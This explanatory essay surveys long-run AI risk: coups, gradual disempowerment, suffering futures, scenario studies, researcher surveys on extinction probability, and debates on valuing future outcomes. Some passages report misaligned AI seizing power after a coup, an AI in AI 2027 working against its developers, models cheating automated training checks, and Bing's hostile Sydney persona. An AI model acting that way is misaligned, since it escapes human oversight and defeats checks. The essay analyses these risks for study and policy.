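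Physical force is the hardest part of a coup to automate. A model can plan an arrest, but someone or something has to carry it out, and building enough reliable military robots would take time. But AI surveillance might let a small loyal force do the work of a large one. The plotters would also have to stop rivals from using similar AI against them, which is why Davidson and colleagues want several independent institutions to have access to the most capable systems.

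People disagree about whether AI systems should themselves refuse to help with a power grab. In its constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, Anthropic instructs it not to help anyone grab power illegitimately. Barak expects this defence to fail, because a model in a secret military facility rarely has enough information to recognise that it is part of a plot, and because armies will demand models that seldom refuse. He would rather give strong AI to courts, legislators and journalists. An AI monitor could read a huge number of documents, and its owners could erase its memory afterwards, so it might be allowed to inspect secrets that no human auditor may see.

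But an auditor's report is useless if the leader already controls the police. Refusals could help even if they are imperfect, because a coup requires many people or machines to obey many orders, some of them blatantly illegal. Relying on either defence alone would be unwise.

A successful coup might not leave its human leaders in charge. A commenter on Davidson and colleagues' forum post points out that plotters who use AI to seize power have to trust it, and can't easily also use other people to keep it in check. Misaligned AI could then take power for itself.

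### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose their influence without any coup or rebellion. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them by voting, buying, striking and protesting. The second is that these systems can't run without people, so those in charge have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably cooperative. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always held.

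A café serves people who have money, and most of them have it because somebody needs their work. Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI did the work, most of labour's income would go to whoever owned the AI, and businesses would turn to customers who could still pay. Competition would speed this up, since a firm that required human approval for every decision would lose to faster rivals. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make AI more necessary.

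States also depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly's argument that this need pushed rulers towards more responsive government. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments invested in education because they needed capable workers, and this helped both countries become democracies about two generations later. "Rentier states", which get their income from oil or similar sources, need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. A government that was funded by taxes on AI companies and used AI for administration and policing might have even less reason to listen.

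The analogy with oil has limits. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, although it still taxes its workers heavily. This suggests that strong institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, at least for some decades.

Culture could drift in the same way. An early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories about it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. The harm was small, but the behaviour spread partly because AI models reproduce it easily.

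Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes, one more severe than the other. In relative disempowerment, the milder one, people stay comfortable but lose their influence. For example, if the economy grew tenfold while people's share of spending fell from all of it to a fifth, they would be twice as rich but control only a fifth of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Early prosperity wouldn't show which outcome was coming, because in the paper's simplified model wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

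*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from capable AI to widespread use, lost jobs and people who can't afford to live. It concludes that much of the protection must come after AI has spread, by managing its place in society and meeting people's needs. Barak thinks voters would insist on this. He considers a permanent underclass untenable while democracy survives, because voters in both American parties share a hostility to AI.

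Kulveit and colleagues answer that redistribution would move the problem from the economy to the state. People who once paid for the government would depend on it for their income, so they would have less power over it just when they needed more. AI companies could also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. The most important disagreement about gradual disempowerment is whether democracy can repair the economy. Barak relies on it to do so, but Kulveit and colleagues expect gradual disempowerment to weaken democracy as well.

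Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the conflict and resistance that could counter it, such as strikes, new political parties or refusal to use the technology. The criticism is partly right. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, but they mostly explain how resistance could fail and say little about when it has succeeded. Still, the timing of resistance matters as much as its strength, because resisting would be hardest after people had lost the jobs and military roles that give them leverage.

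The step most likely to fail is AI replacing people in nearly everything. The bottlenecks that Jones and Tonetti expect to slow economic growth would also protect people, because if society couldn't run without electricians, it would have to listen to them. But this might do little for everyone else unless the electricians acted on their behalf.

### Futures with vast suffering

A future full of suffering may be worse than extinction. It would require the ability to cause suffering on an enormous scale, a reason to cause or ignore it, and a lasting absence of anyone able to stop it.

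Bales describes how extreme concentration of power could produce totalitarian states that use autonomous armies and near-perfect surveillance to keep most people in misery for a very long time. Past tyrannies needed enough people to staff the police and grow food, which limited how far they could go. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that ideologies that destroyed their followers tended to die with them. AI could remove this limit if a state or an ideology no longer needed human supporters to survive.

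Advanced AI could lead to mass suffering even if nobody is cruel. Billions of animals suffer in factory farms each year because farming them this way makes meat cheap, and a richer civilisation that was just as indifferent could cause even more suffering. The number of victims could be larger still if some AI systems can suffer, because a company could run millions of copies of one program.

This last possibility is the most speculative, since nobody knows whether software can feel anything. A dictator's motive is uncertain too, since one with almost unlimited wealth could make people comfortable at little cost, and contented subjects are easier to rule. But the argument from indifference applies even without a dictator, as long as an activity is profitable and its victims can't object.

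### Many small harms instead of one large one

In most stories of AI catastrophe, everything is lost at a single moment. Kasirzadeh calls this the "decisive" view and contrasts it with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. In her 2040 scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and people can't tell real documents from fakes. Governments respond to unrest with more surveillance, which provokes more unrest.

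A society that needs two years to recover from a serious shock can cope indefinitely if one strikes every three years. But if its hospitals and ministries weaken until each recovery takes four years, damage builds up, even though the shocks are no larger or more frequent than before.

Bales explains several ways in which AI could slow recovery like this:

- **Unrest:** lost jobs and rising inequality can turn people against the political system, especially ambitious people who see no way into the elite.
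- **Exhaustion:** repeated emergencies use up staff and money. At its peaks, Covid left little spare capacity in Britain's health system.
- **Insulation of the rich:** people with private hospitals and guarded homes have less reason to fix public problems.
- **Disinformation:** people who can't agree on what is happening will struggle to agree on a response.

As harms accumulate and interact, they could open several other routes to the worst outcomes by concentrating power, leaving AI systems in charge of most decisions, or making a deliberate AI takeover easier.

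The argument makes a stronger case that such a collapse is possible than that it is likely. Bales sets aside AI's benefits, such as better cyber defence. He also admits that one harm can reduce another, as when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation. Jedlička's complaint that resistance is missing also applies here, although Kasirzadeh's diagram of the process includes partial recoveries.

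Barak's "hot mess" is a more political version of the same idea. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, data centre construction slows, and the scarce computing power goes to the richest customers. Then terrorists use AI in a serious attack. The American government panics and stops the general release of new models, leaving the best ones to AI laboratories and national security agencies. China stops publishing its models and starts a secret programme. Eventually one country believes it has a large but temporary lead, and strikes first.

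RAND researchers who examined six ways AI could cause a major war think it probably won't. But Barak's story doesn't require very advanced AI, because the final decision depends on what a government believes about its rival. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for upheaval caused by the expectation of superintelligence, whether or not it arrives, and compares such expectations to a bank run. Just as a healthy bank can fail because its customers think it is failing, a government that expects its rival to gain a permanent lead may attack even if the expectation is wrong.

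## What lies between the extremes, and how likely is each outcome?

AI might make the world richer but more unequal, or cure diseases while filling the news with convincing fakes. Futures like these get less attention than utopia or extinction, but AI researchers on average give them a combined probability of about two-thirds. Scenario studies describe how they could come about, and surveys measure how likely people think they are.

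### Scenario studies

In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) present five scenarios written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They consulted experts, listed the main uncertainties and combined different ways these could be resolved into consistent stories. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how many organisations develop the most advanced systems. Each starts from stated assumptions, runs year by year and then splits into alternative endings.

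In "The Plateau", AI companies run short of good training data, and progress slows during 2026. At the start of 2027 the leading company gambles on one last enormous training run. In the better ending, the run disappoints and investment collapses, but cheap AI tools keep spreading, doctors learn to check what the AI recommends, and essential services build strong cyber defences. In the worse ending, the run succeeds. A rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and by December 2027 a research collective has broken its safeguards. Ransomware then overwhelms shops, delivery networks and city governments, and society survives with better defences but much less trust.

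The scenario with better technology ends worse because powerful models spread before most organisations are ready for them, and few listen when the developer urges them to improve their security. In the other scenario, slow progress gives everyone time to adapt.

The danger in a second scenario, "Big AI", is that a few American companies dominate because hardly anyone else can afford the computing power. In one ending, digital workers that run around the clock drive growth at the expense of human labour. In the other, the companies become so powerful that even governments can't challenge them. People could live comfortably in either world and still have little say in how it works.

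*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, has two endings that follow from one decision. They based it on trend extrapolations, expert feedback and war games. Staff at the leading American company find evidence that their newest AI is working against them, and a small committee has to decide whether to slow down. If the company races on to stay ahead of China, AI eventually kills nearly everyone. If it slows down, it shuts off the suspect system and returns to models whose reasoning people can read. Humanity then becomes enormously wealthy, but the committee has more power than any government in history and could become a dictatorship.

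Detailed stories are useful for finding decisions that matter, but they are poor guides to probability. Every added detail makes a story less likely, though it often makes it easier to believe. "The Plateau" predicted that progress would level off by late 2026, but METR's time horizons were still doubling every few months then. It correctly predicted that models would learn to cheat the automatic checks used in training. The *AI 2027* team pushed its expected dates back in late 2025 but has since changed its mind. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists the team's November 2026 update, whose title includes the words "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

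*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the whole field for RAND. Language models wrote most of the first draft, and people directed and checked it. The review traces disagreements about AGI to three questions about speed: whether current methods can get there, how suddenly capabilities would grow, and how quickly society would change in response. In the scenarios, who controls the best systems and whether everyone else has prepared seem to matter at least as much as speed for whether things go well.

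### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the results. One question told respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The average answers were:

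| Effect on humanity | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 23% |
| On balance good | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 21% |
| On balance bad | 18% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 9% |

Researchers collectively give the three middle outcomes a combined 68% chance and rate good outcomes nearly twice as likely as bad ones. Many individual researchers take both extremes seriously. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and six colleagues report that 59% of those who thought bad outcomes more likely than good still gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

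AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, 83% of respondents said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46% were that worried about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. These figures suggest that "on balance bad" mostly means a society with unreliable information, more inequality and stronger dictatorships. They don't show which harm is worst, because people can be very concerned about something that is likely but only moderately bad.

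Forecasters consider some of these intermediate harms far more likely than mass death. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts see a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Without that assumption, the median expert expects little change.

### The 10% figure

The most famous number from AI Impacts comes from a different question, about how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who received this version in 2023, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. For example, if eight researchers answered 5% and two answered 60%, the median would be 5% and the mean would be 16%.

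By December 2024 the median had doubled from 5% to 10%, most likely because of a modest rise in concern. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Many people answer in round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a few people change their minds. The share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to something as bad as extinction was between 38% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording, and 51% in 2024.

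Wording had a larger effect. Researchers gave the extremely bad outcome an average of 9% when they divided 100% among five outcomes, but the average was almost twice as high when they considered extinction or disempowerment alone. People may give an outcome a higher probability when they don't have to lower the probability of another. The word "disempowerment" may also have reminded researchers of futures that "extremely bad" hadn't.

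Researchers with a particular interest in AI risk didn't create the 2023 result, though critics often suspect that the survey attracted people who were already worried. The strongest evidence is that people who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* also says that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that in 2023 about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. This doesn't rule out other kinds of bias. In 2024 AI Impacts contacted 19,874 researchers, but only 10% responded, and it analysed 1,580 of the responses. Portfolio adds that the survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at these venues. The answers are also nearly two years old.

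A larger survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers found that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with the 10% median, because a researcher can think the risk is real and still worry more about something else.

### Why estimates differ so much

Other groups have produced figures from well below 1% to 80%. Most of the spread comes from asking different people about different events over different periods.

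| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 272 AI experts, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2030 | 21.5% for the likeliest single risk |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, May–June 2026 | Global catastrophe caused by AI | 2030 / 2050 | 0.3% / 2% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | 2030 / 2050 | 0.47% / 6% |
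| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 5% (median) |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 10% (median) |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% (median) |
| 50 Nordic researchers and experts, 2026 | Extinction or a comparable loss of control | 2050 | From low to 60–80% |
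| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, September 2026 | Extinction | About 2036 | Over 10% |

The threshold explains the largest gap in the table, between 21.5% and 0.3% for the same year. The higher figure comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study led by MIT FutureTech. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see how others reasoned and then revise their own. The experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if current trends continue. The study counted a million deaths as a catastrophe, or $100 billion in losses, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. The lower figure is for the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, which is 800 times the study's threshold for deaths, so an expert could easily accept both figures.

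The 24 risks shouldn't be added together because their categories overlap, as the researchers warn in GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). One AI-assisted attack on a power grid could count both as a dangerous capability, which got 21.5%, and as a weapon or cyberattack, which got 21% according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*. With sensible, cost-effective precautions, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five. The five listed in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* include weapons, power centralisation and unemployment, so the experts expect precautions to help but not to be enough.

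An estimate of the chance that a tenth of humanity dies doesn't set an upper limit on the chance of extinction or disempowerment, because humanity could be disempowered without many people dying.

Deadlines matter too. Estimates with different deadlines are easier to compare as a yearly risk. If the risk is the same every year, a probability p over n years corresponds to a yearly risk of

r = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

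Assuming a constant annual risk, the safety leaders' 25% by 2100 works out at about 0.4% a year, Hubinger's 10% within a decade at about 1%, and the expert panel's 2% by 2050 at only 0.08%. Hubinger's forecast is therefore more alarming than the safety leaders', even though his percentage is smaller. A constant risk is unrealistic, since most of the danger may come in the years around the arrival of superintelligence, but the calculation shows how misleading a percentage without a date can be.

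The rest of the gap probably comes from who answered. The 59 safety leaders were attending a summit on existential security. People who consider the danger large are more likely to make a career of reducing it, although they have also thought about it more than most. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an even higher average, 50.5%, among a Harvard audience that had chosen to attend an event about AI risk. Even people in the same profession can disagree sharply. In a Swedish newspaper's survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, described in Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at the same university put the risk at 60–80%, others called it low, and some said nobody knows enough to give a number.

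People tend to drop these details when they repeat the figures. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes a researcher who describes AI Impacts' result as a 10% chance that AI "kills us all", which leaves out disempowerment. Hubinger gave his estimate for "the next decade", but a summary in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes this to "this decade", which would end about six years sooner. A more careful article, Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*, explains that the estimate is Hubinger's own, not Anthropic's, and that he considers the risk from current models low.

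### Forecasts made by AI

The four leading AI models in the table supply forecasts for the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard announced in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). AIRO takes the median of their forecasts and can update it as events unfold. For 2050, the forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

AIRO also forecasts an 8.5% chance that a catastrophe of any cause will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. The models' 6% figure for AI suggests that AI accounts for about 70% of this risk, while the human panel's figures, 2% out of 4.2%, suggest about half. Both shares may be too low, because AIRO counts only cases where AI is the "proximate", or immediate, cause. A nuclear war that began because one country feared its rival's AI might not count.

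The case for trusting AIRO is that in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own forecasting test. This is weak evidence that AI can predict an unprecedented catastrophe in 2050, because forecasts can be scored only once the answers are known, and most of the questions scored so far were about the near future.

The models may also be repeating human opinion. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. The 10% figure matches the median of the latest human survey. The paper warns that the answers probably reflect training data, including published polls, and developers' alignment choices. If so, the models' agreement should count as closer to one opinion than to 241 independent ones. AIRO is most useful for tracking changes, such as whether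 the estimated risk rises after a serious incident.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore these probability estimates. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a solid estimate of a risk comes either from past cases, as when insurers count accidents, or from theory, as when astronomers use the laws of physics to calculate an asteroid's path. Neither method works for human extinction by AI, because it has never happened and no theory lets anyone calculate its probability. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason for a government to base expensive or restrictive policies on that.

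Superforecasters have earned trust in their personal judgement by being right about elections and wars, where a forecaster who says 10% can be checked against a hundred similar cases. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this check doesn't work for rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2050 and another gives 10%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the evidence favours the first by only 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1. It would take about 24 such pairs of forecasts on unrelated risks, with none of the disasters happening, to favour the first forecaster by 10 to 1. If the disaster were extinction, nobody would survive to check the forecasts.

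AI Impacts replies that the surveys disprove the old claim that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction. More importantly, it argues, governments have to guess how large the risk is, because they are assuming it is small if they leave AI alone and large if they restrict it. The guesses of thousands of informed people may be better than an official's unspoken hunch. AI Impacts accepts that the numbers are rough and considers them a reason to study the problem urgently, not a direct basis for policy.

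Narayanan and Kapoor are right to doubt precise estimates, because no existing evidence can distinguish a true risk of 2% from one of 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, seems to agree. In International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he calls a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but also says that "nobody knows how to estimate it". AI Impacts is right that ignorance doesn't make the risk negligible. An estimate of one in a million is a much more confident claim than a range of 1% to 20%, so it needs better evidence.

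The question also has to be clear, and even professionals get this wrong. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its expert panel what share of the panel would eventually say that AI progress had been "rapid" by 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that a predicted share of the panel is not a probability of rapid progress. Someone could be certain both that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and that most will choose something else. The institute corrected the wording, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

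### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of AI's abilities can be checked against results, and in recent years most experts have underestimated how fast AI would improve. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached it in July 2025.

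AI Impacts' surveys show a similar pattern. In 2016, researchers thought there was an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The expected wait fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18, though only eight years had passed. Well-informed forecasts should move later about as often as earlier, so three moves in the same direction suggest that researchers kept underestimating the pace.

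When the same researchers were asked when machines could do every occupation, they chose 2098, 56 years later than their date for machines that beat people at every task. Some delay is reasonable if they were thinking about regulation or public resistance, but both questions were supposed to be about feasibility. A gap this large suggests that many respondents don't have a settled view.

Forecasts of AI's effects on society have sometimes been premature. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. AI became good at reading scans, but hospitals still employ radiologists and need more of them. A forecaster can therefore predict AI's abilities correctly but misjudge their effects on society, and estimates of catastrophe depend on both. People who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics have good reason to expect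 AGI sooner, but less reason to raise their estimate of extinction risk, since faster progress could also bring better defences.

In the same 2022 tournament, experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. Both groups underestimated AI's progress, which weakens the usual presumption that superforecasters are more accurate but doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction.

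Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whose probabilities deserve trust. They argue that governments should prepare for AGI as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. Narayanan and Kapoor take a fairly similar view and favour policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates. Such policies are easy to find when they require little sacrifice, as with better cyber defences. It is harder to decide without estimating the probabilities when a policy would sacrifice large benefits, as a long pause in AI development might.

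Sarma and colleagues also want conditional forecasts, such as how much a particular policy would lower the risk, because a minister can't decide what to do from a 20% estimate alone. They suggest agreeing in advance on events that would force a change of plan, such as AI completing, without help, software projects that take people several weeks, or AI automating more than half of AI research. Officials who disagree about whether the risk is 2% or 25% could still agree to act when one of these happens.

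## What makes one outcome better than another?

To decide how much to give up to reach or avoid an outcome, people need a standard for judging which outcomes are better, not just an estimate of how likely each one is. The usual standards rank even fairly ordinary futures differently.

### Two futures and five standards

Suppose AI leads to one of two worlds, each with ten billion people. In the rich world the average income is $200,000 a year and most diseases have a cure, but twelve people own all the AI systems and make every important decision, and nobody can remove them. In the self-governing world the average income is $40,000 and medicine is only a little better than today's, but people choose their governments and can change the rules. On a scale from 0 to 10, average wellbeing is 8 in the rich world and 6 in the self-governing one.

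| Standard | Better world | What could reverse the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare, now and later | Rich | The self-governing world keeps improving and the rich one doesn't |
| Welfare of people now alive | Rich | The route to the rich world is much more dangerous |
| Fair distribution | Self-governing | The poorest are better off in the rich world |
| Human agency | Self-governing | Voters leave every decision to AI anyway |
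| Keeping options open | Self-governing | A weak government fails to stop a disaster that closes them all |

The rich world starts with more total welfare, 80 billion points to the self-governing world's 60 billion. But suppose the rich world stays at 8 because its rulers see no reason to change anything, while the self-governing world rises to 9 after its first century. The self-governing world's cumulative total catches up after three centuries and is higher from then on. Someone who cares only about welfare could therefore choose the poorer world for the sake of people who don't exist yet.

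People who care about fairness can also disagree about which world is better. If the poorest tenth live on $30,000 in the rich world and $20,000 in the other, those who want the poorest to do as well as possible will choose the rich world, but those who object to inequality itself won't.

Some people value agency for its own sake and think a country should run its own affairs even if it runs them badly. Others value agency as protection, because twelve rulers who don't need anyone's work could cut that $200,000 to nothing. The second group might accept the rich world if they could trust the rulers completely, but the first group wouldn't.

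Keeping options open appeals to people who doubt that anyone knows what the best future looks like. In *Better Futures*, an essay series from the research group Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) uses "viatopia" to mean a world that can guide itself towards a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. Such a world would probably have very little existential risk, room for many moral views, and careful ways of making big decisions. A drawback of keeping every option open is that a society couldn't permanently ban anything, including slavery.

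### Extinction and future generations

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, asked people to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger. With today's population, the first war would leave about 80 million survivors, whose descendants might rebuild and live on for millions of years, while the second would prevent all of those lives.

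In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live if civilisation settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It has about 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, it could hold 10^23 people at a time. If civilisation instead ran human minds as software, using the energy of each star for computing, it could support about 10^38 lives a century. Even on the lower estimate, each second of delay in settling the supercluster means the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives.

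Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, although his argument seems to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

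In his 2013 article *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, "maxipok", for people who want to do good impartially. He argued that they should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe, because a recoverable disaster, however terrible, would destroy only a small part of the value of a very long future.

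The argument requires that a person's welfare count about the same regardless of when they live and how many other people exist, but it doesn't require strict utilitarianism. Bostrom thinks the argument still holds with some discounting of the future, but an ordinary constant discount rate would weaken it a lot. At 1% a year, an endless stream of equal annual benefits is worth only about a hundred times one year's benefit.

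### Do people who may never exist count?

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction harms the people it kills, but not people who are never born because of it. The view leaves out most future people even if humanity survives, because any major policy affects who meets whom and which children they have. Most of the people alive in 2200 under one policy would not have existed under another, so the policy can't have made them worse off.

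On this view, Bostrom reasons, extinction that took an average of 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive would be a huge disaster, but roughly comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would be one very important goal among several.

The answer changes if people now alive could live to benefit from advanced technology, perhaps for an extremely long time. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%. Extinction would then deprive them of far more than 40 years of life, but so would dying of old age before the technology arrived. People who hold the person-affecting view therefore have reason to want both speed and safety, and have to trade some of one for the other.

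The view implies that a policy that made the world miserable in 2200 would wrong nobody, as long as it changed who was born. Most people would find that very hard to accept, which is a good reason to give future people some weight. But it doesn't show that preventing a happy life from starting is as bad as ending one, and the astronomical numbers depend on treating the two as similar.

### Are the numbers too large?

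The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future people count, but doubts that reducing risk today has astronomical value. Humanity also has to survive every later century, so surviving this one doesn't secure the next million years.

Suppose each century that humanity gets through is worth v, and the risk of extinction is r in every century. The expected value of the future is then

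v × (1 − r) / r

If the risk of extinction is 20% every century, the expected value of the future is only four centuries of human life. Removing all of this century's risk, while leaving later risk unchanged, raises that to five. In this model the gain is exactly one century, whether the risk is 20% or 1%. A century of human life is worth a great deal, but not an astronomical amount. Oddly, someone who believes the world will always be very dangerous has less reason to prevent extinction now.

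Bostrom's conclusion holds only if the danger is temporary. If the risk fell to one in a million per century after this one, perhaps because people had settled many planets or had a trustworthy superintelligence to protect them, then humanity could expect to last about a million centuries if it survived this one. Even a 1% chance of such safety would add ten thousand centuries to humanity's expected future.

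That reply is mathematically correct, but it makes the whole case depend on guesses about the risk in the distant future and how many people would live in each century. Bostrom's two population estimates differ by a factor of 10^15, and the larger one assumes that software can have experiences like ours. If a conclusion comes from multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous benefit, a small error in the probability can matter more than everything else in the calculation. The case for preventing extinction is more secure when it also counts the eight billion people who would die.

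### Survival times value

Maxipok also has a problem for people who accept the large numbers. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, imagine that terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its authoritarian habits and lack of diversity would make civilisation 5% worse for the rest of time. The value of creating it, compared with doing nothing, is

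(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

where P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, K is the value of the future if humanity avoids it, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the world without and with the government. If K₀ is 1, this comes to 0.01 − 0.05, or a loss of 0.04. Maxipok recommends the world government anyway, because the rule looks only at the chance of catastrophe.

MacAskill uses the same idea in a general method for comparing priorities. He approximates the expected value of the long-run future as S × F. S, for "surviving", is the chance of getting through the century without extinction or anything else that leaves the future nearly worthless. F, for "flourishing", is how good the future would be on average if we survive, as a share of the best humanity could feasibly achieve. He estimates S at about 80% and F at about 10%.

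| Change | Survival | Share of attainable value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% | 0.08 |
| Make survival certain | 100% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Triple the value | 80% | 30% | 0.24 |

On these numbers, making survival certain would add 0.02 to the product. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would add the same amount, and tripling it to 30% would add eight times as much. A perfect future, with F at 100%, would add 0.72, which is 36 times the gain from certain survival.

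The ratio depends heavily on the estimates. In Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) to the essays, it is 1.9 if survival is 65% likely and the future would achieve 50% of its potential, but 9,801 if those figures are 99% and 1%. MacAskill concludes only that improving the future deserves roughly as much priority as ensuring survival, because improving it may be much harder.

Another argument for improving the future is that the worlds people save from catastrophe may be worse than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. F then averages 10%. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world was badly run. The expected value of F falls to 1.9%, so saving the world would be worth about a fifth of what it seemed. The worlds saved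 could instead be better than average if the same discoveries made AI both more dangerous and more useful.

### Why a near-best future may be a narrow target

It may seem strange to think that humanity could survive, become rich and still achieve only a tenth of what it might. Most people would call MacAskill and Assadi's "common-sense utopia" close to perfect. In it, a hundred billion happy, free people live in peace on a restored Earth, with little suffering among animals or digital beings.

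Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, argues that on most plausible moral views, a future can be good in many ways and still fall far short of the best one. A civilisation has to get many things right, and a serious failure in any of them could lose most of the value. If value is the product of ten factors and the future scores 80% on each, it achieves only about 11% of the possible value. A society could treat people very well and still do terribly if it ran a trillion digital minds in misery, or if it used nearly all of its resources on something worthless.

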